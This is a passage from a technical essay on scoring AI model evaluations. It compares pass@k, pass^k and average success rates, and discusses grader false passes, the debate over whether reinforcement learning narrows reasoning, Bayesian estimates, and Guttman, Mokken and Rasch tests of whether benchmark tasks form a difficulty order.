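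The rule becomes much more fragile when an evaluator combines it with the hardest-passed rule, as the at-least-once version does. Suppose B's true chances of success equal its observed success rates. In a new evaluation with five attempts per task, B would have a 33% chance of failing all five attempts at task 8. Its at-least-once score would then nearly always drop from 8 to 6, while those failures would lower its any-success count by only one task.

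### How false passes accumulate

A false pass is a success that doesn't reflect the ability under test. The model may have guessed the answer, or the grader may have accepted a wrong one. If each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Even a very low false-pass rate becomes a problem when there are many tasks. If ten tasks are far beyond the model and each attempt has a 1% chance of a false pass, ten attempts at each task give a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one false pass. The expected average success rate on these tasks rises from zero to 1%. The expected any-success rate rises to almost 10%, which amounts to about one extra task. A score based on the hardest task with any success jumps to one of these tasks in 63% of evaluations.

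More attempts make the average more precise, but they inflate the any-success score on impossible tasks. At 50 attempts per task, the average on those tasks is still about 1%, while the any-success rate is 39%.

Measured error rates for graders are about this size. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models attempt 160 accounting tasks eight times each. A language model judged every answer against a list of criteria, with a median of ten per task. In a sample that human experts also graded, the judge wrongly marked as met 28 of the 867 criteria that the answers had not met, or about 3%. If a model gives eight answers that each miss one criterion, and the judge errs independently each time, the judge has a 23% chance of overlooking at least one miss.

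Errors in the other direction distort pass^k. The same judge wrongly rejected 21 of 820 criteria that the answers had met. If these errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with ten criteria would pass 77% of the time, and eight perfect answers would all pass only 13% of the time. Real errors probably recur on the same ambiguous criteria, which would change these figures, but a very low pass^8 may still be partly due to the judge's errors.

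Technical breakdowns have a similar effect. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts software errors during a run as failures, while Benchek and colleagues exclude runs that fail for reasons outside the model's control. If 2% of runs break down at random and count as failures, a perfect model's pass^8 falls to 85%, but its pass@8 stays near 100%.

### When one success is enough

The main argument for using the any-success rule to test for dangerous abilities is that one success can prove an ability exists. A model that writes a working attack on a secure program once in 20 attempts can write such an attack, despite the 19 failures. A careless reader could conclude from the 5% average that the model is harmless, even though a criminal who can run it 20 times may get a working attack.

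The same argument applies to honest users who can check the results. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate many programs and keep one that passes. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of picking the best of *k* attempts with advance knowledge of the tests.

Repeated attempts lose most of their benefit when there is no way to check which ones succeeded. Chen and colleagues trained an improved version of Codex that solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% at least once in 100 attempts. When they submitted only the program out of the 100 to which the model assigned the highest average probability, without running the tests, they solved 44.5%. Retrying also doesn't help a customer whose flight the model has already cancelled by mistake.

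An evaluator can reasonably answer the objection about guesses and grader errors by checking the successes, since any false pass is among them and the hardest tasks have few. For example, someone can read the transcript of Model B's single success on task 8 to see whether B solved the task, which takes much less work than checking all 40 attempts. The evaluator can also choose tasks that are almost impossible to pass by guessing, such as writing a program that must pass many hidden tests. With either remedy, the evaluator still misses correct answers that the grader rejected.

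The objection that the rule ignores reliability is harder to answer, because a task counts as solved whether the model succeeds in one attempt out of 100 or in all 100. Evaluators who use the rule can only reply that they are measuring something other than reliability, and report the average success rate or pass^k alongside it.

The score also depends on *k*, and no particular value is correct. Stating *k* helps, but reporting pass@k for several values is better, since two models can switch rank as *k* grows. The best temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is, also changes with *k*. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who uses one temperature for every *k* will therefore understate the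 model's score at some values.

### The dispute over large *k*

Some researchers treat pass@k with *k* in the hundreds as the limit of what a model can solve by reasoning. The dispute over this view began with a common training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. The model before this training is called the base model.

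*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find, in fewer attempts, solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

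The base models may have been guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k* (not the later paper of the same name on code-writing agents), examined a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The base model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because someone picking among the 30 values at random would have a 97% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in just 100 attempts.

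Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They found the same reversal on programming problems, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest mathematics problems the models solved, those with success rates below 5%. In a set of school-level problems, the base and trained models each solved 25 such questions. At least one attempt contained valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 and 23 of the trained model's. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, they found valid reasoning from the base model for five of six questions, after setting aside one unclear case. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole effect.

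Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a much larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and reached a different conclusion. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and had a language model judge the reasoning several times per attempt. Under ordinary pass@k, they found the same reversal as Yue and colleagues. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two other benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on a fifth, which includes many physics problems. The judge can also make mistakes, and with 1,024 attempts even rare ones matter. However, results on the AIME problems were similar when every judgement of an attempt had to be favourable.

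In a later paper, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) tries to explain how training could lose solutions. Training uses small groups of attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, so training rarely has a correct solution to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's output less varied, and the rare solution can disappear. Zhou found that the losses were concentrated on problems that the base model solved in less than 10% of attempts but had a fair chance of solving at least once in 256. When Zhou changed the training to keep the model close to the base model on these problems, it did better than a model trained the ordinary way, both at *k* = 1 and at large *k*.

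The reversal is therefore well supported, and the disagreement is mostly about what to call it. As *k* grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance of success. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k*, even random text would contain the correct reasoning, so no value of *k* separates ability from luck. A pass@128 score usefully measures what a user could obtain with 128 attempts and a reliable way to check them, but it is not a limit on the model's reasoning. Zhou recommends reporting the whole curve, from *k* = 1 to 256.

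Dragoi and colleagues propose replacing the choice of *k* with a choice of reliability. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of tasks on which the model's success rate is at least τ. For models A and B it gives:

| Required success rate, τ | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Model B | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure. If G(τ) is the value of Cover@τ, then

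pass@k = ∫₀¹ *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ.

When *k* is 1, pass@*k* gives every level of reliability equal weight and equals the average success rate. When *k* is 100, success rates below 3% receive 95% of the weight, so a high pass@100 can come almost entirely from tasks that the model hardly ever solves.

The choice of τ changes real rankings too. Dragoi and colleagues compared models trained with two algorithms, GRPO and PPO, on a set of integration problems. The GRPO model solved 66% of the problems in at least 20% of its attempts, compared with 60% for the PPO model. When the threshold was 80% of attempts, the PPO model was ahead, with 56% of the problems to the GRPO model's 49%.

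Researchers still use pass@k in both ways. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, describe pass@k at a sufficiently large *k* as a measure of the boundary of a model's reasoning. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, report that their training method raised the average pass@8 of two small models by 2.60 and 2.21 points. This is a much more modest claim, that eight attempts are slightly more likely to include a correct one.

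### Any-success scores in recent evaluations

On the accounting benchmark, current models' scores differ widely depending on the measure. The highest pass@8 that Benchek and colleagues recorded was 21.5%, or about 34 of the 160 tasks, by Muse Spark 1.1. The highest pass^8 was 2.6%, or about four tasks, by GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 had the highest main score, the average share of criteria met, at 56.4%. Chance may partly explain why a different model led on each measure, since Claude Fable 5 trailed Muse Spark 1.1 on pass@8 by only about two tasks. But the best pass@8 is about eight times the best pass^8, and that gap is far too large to be chance. The models can sometimes complete about a fifth of the tasks, but they can complete very few of them reliably.

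Security evaluators often count any success, since an attacker needs only one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 challenges in the Atomic suite at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. Yet Astra did better than Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges in FrontierCyber, a suite of attacks on real software and hardware. The Atomic counts can't show whether Astra is weaker on the two challenges it never solved or Sol was lucky on them.

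Mixing the two kinds of score can also mislead. Irregular reports that Sol solved 7 of the 11 scenarios (64%) in another suite, CyScenarioBench, and that Astra had an average success rate of 59% there. Someone comparing these figures might think the newer model, Astra, had done worse, but Sol's average success rate was 27%.

Developers have used large values of *k* in their own tests. The website AI World reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench at pass@30. That would put it level with Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every puzzle Anthropic ran on every attempt. A model with a 10% chance of solving each puzzle would score 96%, so pass@30 stops distinguishing between models while they still fail most attempts. It is still useful for ruling out an ability, because 30 failures are better evidence of inability than one.

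### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that evaluators should stop ranking models by pass@k and estimate success rates directly, with a statement of uncertainty. Their method starts from the assumption that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each task. It then updates this assumption with the results. After *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimated success rate is

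(*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For Model B's single success on task 8, this gives 2/7, or 29%. For five failures it gives 1/7, or 14%, rather than zero, because failing five times doesn't prove that success is impossible. The model's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

Models A and B both score 51.8%. The method also gives a range of plausible values, roughly 42% to 61% for A and 41% to 62% for B. Hariri and colleagues advise evaluators not to declare a winner when such ranges overlap. Evaluators can calculate the range with a short formula, whereas pass@k usually requires resampling the results many times. The method can also handle partly correct answers and use results from an older version of a model as a starting point. In simulations, the older results helped when the new model had made few attempts, but giving them too much weight made the rankings worse later.

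If every task gets the same number of attempts, the method ranks models in the same order as the average success rate does, because it estimates each task's success rate by moving the observed rate slightly towards 50%, using the same rule for every model. The method therefore can't distinguish A from B any better than the average can.

To test it, Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models 80 times on each of four mathematics competitions. They measured how many attempts each scoring method needed before its ranking matched the final one and stopped changing. On one competition, the Bayesian method needed 44 attempts on average, and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, no method reached a stable ranking within 80 attempts.

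This comparison favours averaging because the final ranking was itself based on the average over all 80 attempts. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it might produce a different ranking even with unlimited attempts. Hariri and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true success rates, but they again defined the correct ranking by the average. The experiments therefore show that pass@k is an inefficient way to find out which model succeeds most often, but not that it is a poor way to find out which model can succeed at least once.

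The simulations are more useful as a warning about small differences between models. Two simulated models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 attempts per question, the method ranked them correctly 84% of the time. Reaching about 95% took almost 200 attempts per question. The stated uncertainty covers only random variation between attempts at those 30 questions. Benchek and colleagues calculate their ranges by resampling the tasks, which also accounts for the chance that a different set of tasks would have favoured another model.

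The same Bayesian reasoning can be applied to pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For a task with one success in five attempts, the Bayesian estimate of pass@3 is 58%, close to the usual formula's 60%. For a task with no successes in five, the usual formula gives zero and the Bayesian estimate is 33%. Most of that 33% comes from the starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely, which is far too generous for a task that no model has ever solved.

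## Testing whether the tasks really form an order

A hardest-passed score, unlike pass@k, depends on the order of the tasks, because "level 6" is informative only if a model that passes task 6 can usually also pass tasks 1 to 5. Whether this holds depends on the models as much as on the tasks, and an evaluator can check it against results. The methods come from social science, where researchers have asked the same question about surveys and school tests since the 1940s.

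### Guttman's hypothesis

A common illustration of Guttman's idea uses five questions about whether you would accept immigrants as residents of your country, as residents of your town, in your neighbourhood, next door, and as your child's husband or wife. Anyone who says yes to the last question will presumably say yes to the other four, which would make the answers cumulative.

A Guttman scale is a hypothesis about how a particular population will respond, and writing good questions can't guarantee one. Another population may respond differently, so a ranking of tasks that worked for last year's models may fail for this year's. Perfect scales are rare, although researchers have found approximate ones for narrow skills and areas of knowledge.

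One can also state the hypothesis without ranking the tasks, as the claim that of any two models, one passes every task the other passes. The invented models A and B contradict this claim. With a majority pass mark, A passes tasks 1, 2, 3 and 4, while B passes tasks 1, 3, 4 and 6. No ranking fits both models, because A's results require task 2 to be easier than task 6, and B's require the opposite. One model's results can't refute the hypothesis on their own, because an evaluator could always rank the tasks that model passed as easier than the ones it failed. Testing an order therefore requires either several models or a ranking chosen in advance.

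Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility measures how close real results come to a perfect scale. An error is a result that the evaluator would have to change to make a model's record cumulative, using as few changes as possible. Then

reproducibility = 1 − errors / total number of results.

The customary minimum reproducibility for a usable scale is 0.90. Model A's record needs no changes to be perfectly cumulative, and model B's needs two, for example changing task 2 to a pass and task 6 to a failure. The two models have 16 results between them, so their reproducibility is 1 − 2/16 = 0.875, just below the minimum. Adding a third model with a perfectly cumulative record would raise it to 1 − 2/24 = 0.92, above the minimum, even though B's results would be unchanged.

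A more serious weakness is that chance alone can produce a high coefficient. If coin tosses decided a model's eight results, its reproducibility would average 0.73, because a random record is usually only two or three changes away from some cumulative one. Model B's reproducibility by itself is 0.75, only slightly higher.

Tasks with very different pass rates make the problem worse. Suppose 100 models try two tasks, 80 pass the easier one, 40 pass the harder one, and success on one is unrelated to success on the other. About 20% × 40% = 8% of the models will fail the easier task and pass the harder one. Each of these eight records needs one change to fit the order, so there are eight errors in 200 results, and the reproducibility is 0.96. That is well above the customary minimum, even though a model's result on one task doesn't help predict its result on the other.

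### Counting order violations

A more direct approach is to count order violations (an easier task failed and a harder one passed). With a majority pass mark, the example gives:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Model B fails task 2 but passes tasks 3, 4 and 6, and it fails task 5 but passes task 6. A model has the most violations when every task it fails is easier than every task it passes, and that maximum is its number of passes times its number of failures. Both models have four passes and four failures, so the maximum for each is 16.

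B's four violations out of 16 are weak evidence that the difficulty order has anything to do with B's performance. Shuffling B's four passes and four failures at random would give eight violations on average, but 12 of the 70 possible arrangements (17%) have four or fewer. A's record is much better evidence, because only one of the 70 arrangements has no violations.

The count can also make one odd task look like widespread disorder. Three of B's four violations involve task 2. If the evaluator decided that task 2 was harder than task 6 and moved it up the ranking, B would have only one violation left, but A would have two. A single attempt can also change the count. With one fewer success on task 6, B would have two violations instead of four.

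### Mokken's probabilistic version

Guttman's hypothesis leaves no room for luck. In 1971 the Dutch political scientist Rob Mokken proposed a more forgiving version, in which people who pass a hard item are more likely to pass an easy one but don't always do so. To measure how well a set of items fits, he used a coefficient named H, after earlier work by the psychologist Jane Loevinger:

H = 1 − observed violations / expected violations.

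The expected number of violations is the number that would occur if results on different tasks were unrelated. In each pair of tasks, the easier task is the one that more models pass. The expected number for the pair is the number of models, times the share that fail the easier task, times the share that pass the harder one. The evaluator adds up the observed violations over all pairs and divides by the total expected violations.

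In the example with 100 models and two unrelated tasks, eight models are expected to break the order. If eight do, H is 0, whereas the coefficient of reproducibility was 0.96. If only two do, H is 0.75. Perfectly cumulative results give an H of 1. By convention, items with an H below 0.3 do not form a scale. An H from 0.3 to 0.4 indicates a weak scale, from 0.4 to 0.5 a moderate one, and above 0.5 a strong one.

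Two models are far too few to calculate a meaningful H. Simulations suggest that a Mokken analysis needs roughly 250 to 500 test-takers if the items are good and 1,250 to 1,750 if they are poor. Few AI evaluations include that many models. Those that do often count several versions of the same model, which provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

The scores an evaluator can justify depend on the assumptions behind the summary H. Mokken's basic version assumes that a single ability determines each model's chances of success, that once this ability is known, a model's result on one task gives no further information about its result on another, and that the chance of success on any task never falls as ability rises. These assumptions justify ranking models by their total number of successes, because a more able model has at least as good a chance on every task, so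 its expected total can't be lower. The same argument applies to pass@k, which also rises with the chance of success on each task.

It isn't enough to justify a hardest-passed score, because the tasks may change places. Suppose a weaker and a stronger model have these chances of success:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Task X | 40% | 60% |
| Task Y | 20% | 90% |

The stronger model does better on both tasks, as the basic version requires. But Y is the harder task for the weaker model and the easier one for the stronger model, so no single difficulty ranking is right for both models.

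Mokken's stricter version, double monotonicity, rules this out by assuming that tasks keep the same order of difficulty at every level of ability. A level means the same thing for every model only if this assumption holds. Rules that start a test partway up the scale or stop it early also depend on it, as does the expectation that a success curve will cross a threshold only once. A high H doesn't show that the stricter assumption holds. To test it, an evaluator can rank the tasks separately for weak and strong models and compare the two rankings.

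Even double monotonicity only puts success rates in order. Measuring the distance between tasks takes a statistical model with stronger assumptions.

Models A and B probably violate even the basic version. A succeeded five times on task 2 and B only once, but B succeeded three times on task 6 and A never did. If one ability governed both tasks, one of the models would have to be at least as good as the other on both. The gap on task 2 is hard to explain by chance, since if the models were equally good at it, A would get at least five of their six successes only 2% of the time. The gap on task 6 is less conclusive, because equally good models would produce a result where B gets all three successes 8% of the time.

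### Early tests on language models

In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether language models that can solve harder problems can also solve easier ones. They built 732 pairs of questions in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The harder question in each pair required every step of the easier one plus something more. For example, the easier question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the harder one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. This design avoids most arguments about which question is harder.

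The consistency score is the chance that a model passes the easier question of a pair, given that it passed the harder one. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 92.2%, and Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, scored 65.5%. But a model that passes nearly every easy question will score well on this measure even if its failures are unrelated to difficulty. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo passed 88.1% of the easier questions whose harder versions it had passed, only slightly more than its 85.5% on all the easier questions.

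The published figures look different after Mokken's correction for chance. The corrected value is 1 minus the ratio of the failure rate on easier questions after a pass on the harder one to the overall failure rate on easier questions. This is the same calculation as H, but with pairs of questions in place of models.

| | Programming | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, consistency | 88.1% | 91.8% | 96.8% |
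| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B, consistency | 63.1% | 75.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, corrected | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

By this measure, the weaker model's results were more orderly than GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo failed far fewer easy questions, but those failures were scattered almost at random across the pairs. The mathematics figure is imprecise because it is based on a failure rate equivalent to about 11 of the 298 easier questions. Still, a high consistency score mostly reflected a high success rate.

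A second study from that year found even less order. In *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave China's college entrance examination to models released before the 2024 exam papers. Fifty-four experienced examiners marked the written answers without knowing that an AI had produced them. Lei and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty by combining human ratings with comparisons made by language models. These estimates had a correlation of up to 0.94 with expert opinion.

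The models' scores barely depended on this difficulty, and questions of similar difficulty produced very different scores. Lei and colleagues also compared the results with the Rasch model, in which success depends only on ability minus difficulty. The fit had an R² of −0.23, which means the Rasch curve predicted scores worse than guessing the average score for every question. Part of this misfit may come from the difficulty ratings, which aren't necessarily on the scale the Rasch model requires. Inconsistent marking may also have contributed, since the examiners sometimes disagreed about the models' unusual answers. Neither problem fully explains why scores hardly fell from easy questions to hard ones.

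Both studies tested models that are now well over two years old. Later studies used many more models, or much stronger ones, and their results seem to contradict each other.

### Smooth curves and tangled results

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most orderly results in *ZipBench*, a paper on making benchmarks cheaper to run by selecting a small set of questions to stand in for the whole benchmark. Part of their mathematical argument assumes that models' results are roughly cumulative, so they checked this on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag and Winogrande. They ran 20 models on each benchmark several times and recorded how often each model answered each question correctly. They then used a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty from these results, ordered the questions from easiest to hardest, and plotted a moving average of each model's success rate.

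All the curves had the same general shape, with success high on the easy questions, dropping around some point, and staying low on the hard ones. For stronger models, the drop came at harder questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that, apart from noise, stronger models solve what weaker ones solve and more.

A moving average can hide violations of the order, however. Averaging Model B's success rates over each run of three neighbouring tasks gives 73%, 67%, 73%, 60%, 33% and 27%, a nearly smooth decline in which B's failure on task 2 is no longer visible. The difficulty estimates also come from the same kind of results that the curves display, so part of the decline results from how difficulty was estimated. Huang and colleagues judged the pattern by eye and did not calculate H or count violations.

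Their evidence that the benchmark measures a single ability is weaker still. They argue that if it mixed two unrelated skills, some models with equal scores would solve completely different questions, and they saw no such cases. But two models can differ less than that and still differ substantially, as A and B do on a quarter of the questions they solve. ZipBench also describes each model and each question by five numbers rather than one.

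Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, found many exceptions. They used the results of 112 models on questions from ten benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. For each of 3,000 test questions, they estimated how quickly the chance of a correct answer rose with a model's overall ability. Statisticians usually require this slope to be positive or zero, but Yao and colleagues let it take any value. On many questions it was close to zero or negative, so stronger models did no better than weaker ones or did worse.

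Some negative slopes may reflect faulty questions, since a wrong answer key makes a strong model lose marks for being right. A slope can also be close to zero because nearly every model passes, but this explains little here, since all the models got the same result on only 2.7% of the questions. For 42.5% of the questions, the fitted curve predicted nearly the same result for every model, so overall ability gave almost no indication of which models would differ from the rest.

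The second test by Yao and colleagues needs no ranking of tasks. For each pair of models, they calculated the share of the weaker model's correct answers that the stronger model got wrong. In a perfect Guttman scale, this share would always be zero. On two mathematics benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K, it was well above zero for many pairs. For Models A and B, which pass the same number of tasks, it is one in four whichever is treated as the weaker.

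This test rules out Guttman's version but not Mokken's. Suppose two equally good models each have a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. Each will miss about 30% of what the other gets right, just by chance. The models that Yao and colleagues name from the set are older, with freely available weights, such as Llama 2 7B, and several are closely related. Calling one model stronger than another means little when the two are nearly equal.

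An appendix to the paper contains a measure very similar to Guttman's coefficient. Yao and colleagues fitted a statistical model directly to the test results, with one number for each AI model's ability and one for each question's difficulty. It predicts a pass whenever ability exceeds difficulty, so its predictions are perfectly cumulative. They matched 81% of the actual results, compared with 63% for a rule that makes the same prediction for every AI model and question. A single order therefore accounts for much of the pattern in the results, but the match is well short of Guttman's 90% standard.

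The most persuasive evidence against a single order comes from an experiment that Yao and colleagues designed for another purpose. They sent each question to whichever model seemed most likely to answer it correctly, judging only by the question's text. If one model had the best chance on every question, no method of choosing could beat always using that model. But the model with the best overall record answered 55.6% of the test questions correctly, and choosing a model for each question raised this to 65.2%. The gain is unlikely to be luck, because the method had to predict where another model would do better before seeing the answers.

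Using the best model for each benchmark gave 62.0%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from differences between subjects. The rest came from differences between questions within the benchmarks. Huang and colleagues examined one benchmark at a time, so their curves could not show the disorder between subjects.

Long programming tasks that take humans about the same time can vary a lot in difficulty for a single model. METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

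METR normally runs a model six times on each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, it would pass all six runs on 1.6% of them and fail all six on another 1.6%. Its consistent results on two-thirds of the tasks mean that some were easy for it and others practically impossible, although humans needed similar amounts of time for both. Whenever GPT-5 always failed one task and always passed a longer one, the pair violated the expected order, and more runs would be unlikely to change that.

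### Human judgement against model results

METR's example raises the question of whether tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI models. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) compared difficulty for people with difficulty for AI models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that humans had sorted into five levels. They estimated how hard each problem was for AI from the results of 140 models released between July 2023 and September 2025.

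The median difficulty for the models generally rose from each human-rated level to the next, with exceptions within subjects, such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. The estimates were also more spread out at the higher levels, so a high human rating didn't reliably predict how hard an individual problem would be for a model. Qu and colleagues required every slope to be zero or positive, as is usual, so their analysis couldn't detect problems on which stronger models do worse. Yao and colleagues had found such problems by dropping that requirement.

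A set of Dutch word puzzles allows a similar comparison with a much stronger model. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) introduces puzzles with three clues that point to different meanings of one Dutch word. Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. The AI models saw every puzzle six times, with the clues in a different order each time. The table shows some of the models' success rates, with the puzzles grouped by how many of the three people solved them. GPT-5.6 Sol used its highest reasoning setting.

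| People who solved the puzzle | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 43 | 47 | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.8% | 32.3% | 29.6% | 40.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 8.2% |

All 27 models and settings did better on the puzzles that all three people solved than on those that nobody solved. All six OpenAI models and settings available only through the company also improved at every step from zero solvers to one, two and three, but only ten of the 21 models with freely available weights did. The weakest models solve so few puzzles that a handful of successes can reverse the order of two groups.

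Puzzles that are harder for people tend to be harder for GPT-5.6 Sol too, but human difficulty is a poor guide to where Sol's limits are. A ranking based on human results would put the 43 puzzles that nobody solved at the top of the scale, yet Sol solved nearly three-quarters of them. If an evaluator randomly picks one puzzle that all three people solved and one that nobody did, Sol will pass the first and fail the second about 26% of the time, and do the reverse about 3% of the time. In the other 70% or so of cases, Sol will get the same result on both puzzles despite their difference in human difficulty.

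Three people are also a small sample. If 20% of Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, all three people would still fail it about half the time, so the puzzles nobody solved probably include some that are only moderately hard. Van Noord and Voors found that people and models both did better when the answer was a common word, which helps explain why the two rankings partly agree. They also examined the puzzles that Sol solved and people didn't, but could not find a single cause.

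### Why the findings need not conflict

These studies test different claims. The weakest is that average success falls from groups of easier tasks to groups of harder ones. ZipBench's curves support this claim, as do the stronger models' results on the Dutch puzzles. But a smooth average is weak evidence of how any one model does on individual tasks.

A model might always pass 90 of 100 short tasks, 50 of 100 medium tasks and 10 of 100 long tasks, and always fail the others. Its success curve would fall from 90% to 50% to 10%. But a no-failure-below score would stop at the first of the ten short tasks it fails, while an at-least-once score would credit it with a long task. More attempts wouldn't bring the two scores closer, because the result on each task would always be the same. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks are partly like this, with many tasks of similar length that it either always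 passes or always fails.

Averaging over many models can hide differences between them in the same way. If half of all models pass a question, a ranking based on their results gives it medium difficulty, but the question may be easy for models trained heavily on programming and hard for the rest. Each group can have its own consistent order of difficulty, but combining the groups gives a ranking that describes neither well. This can produce near-zero slopes like those Yao and colleagues found.

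The tasks could form a perfect Guttman scale for AI models, but in an order that no human would expect. Huang and colleagues' method would then produce smooth curves, because it takes its order from the models' results, but a test like Lei and colleagues', which relies on human judgement, would show disorder.

An evaluator therefore needs evidence for the particular kind of order that a score relies on. A success curve with many tasks at each level requires only that average success falls as difficulty rises, and the evidence for this is fairly good. SaferAI's conversion to a hardest task relies on the much stronger assumption that a single model's results on individual tasks follow an order chosen without reference to that model. The METR and Dutch results both suggest that strong models' results often don't follow such an order.

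## Statistical models that put ability and difficulty on one scale

A statistical model can score an AI model even when its results break the difficulty order, because the statistical model only predicts the chance of success on each task. The simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each AI model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, *b*. The chance of success in one attempt depends only on the gap between them:

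P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))).

The chance of success is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three. It falls by the same amounts when difficulty is higher. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

We can score Models A and B by assuming that tasks 1 to 8 have difficulties of exactly 1 to 8. This is a stronger assumption than the ranking alone, because it makes the steps between consecutive tasks equal and fixes how much each step lowers the odds of success.

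### Fitting an ability to the results

The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the ability that makes the observed results most probable. For the Rasch model, this is the ability at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. If T is the total number of successes and each task gets *n* attempts, the evaluator solves

T = *n* × (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₈).

The right-hand side always rises with ability, so the equation has only one solution. Both models have 21 successes and a solution of 4.7. The standard error is 1/√(*n* × ΣPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)), which comes to 0.46, so abilities from about 3.8 to 5.6 are plausible.

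| Task (difficulty) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes at 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The equal scores are no accident. If attempts are independent, the probability of a whole record is the product over tasks of

C(*n*, *c*ᵢ) × Pᵢ^*c*ᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ)^(*n* − *c*ᵢ).

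In the Rasch model, Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ) equals exp(θ − *b*ᵢ). Substituting this and collecting terms splits the product into two parts:

[exp(θT) × Π(1 − Pᵢ)ⁿ] × [Π C(*n*, *c*ᵢ) exp(−*b*ᵢ*c*ᵢ)].

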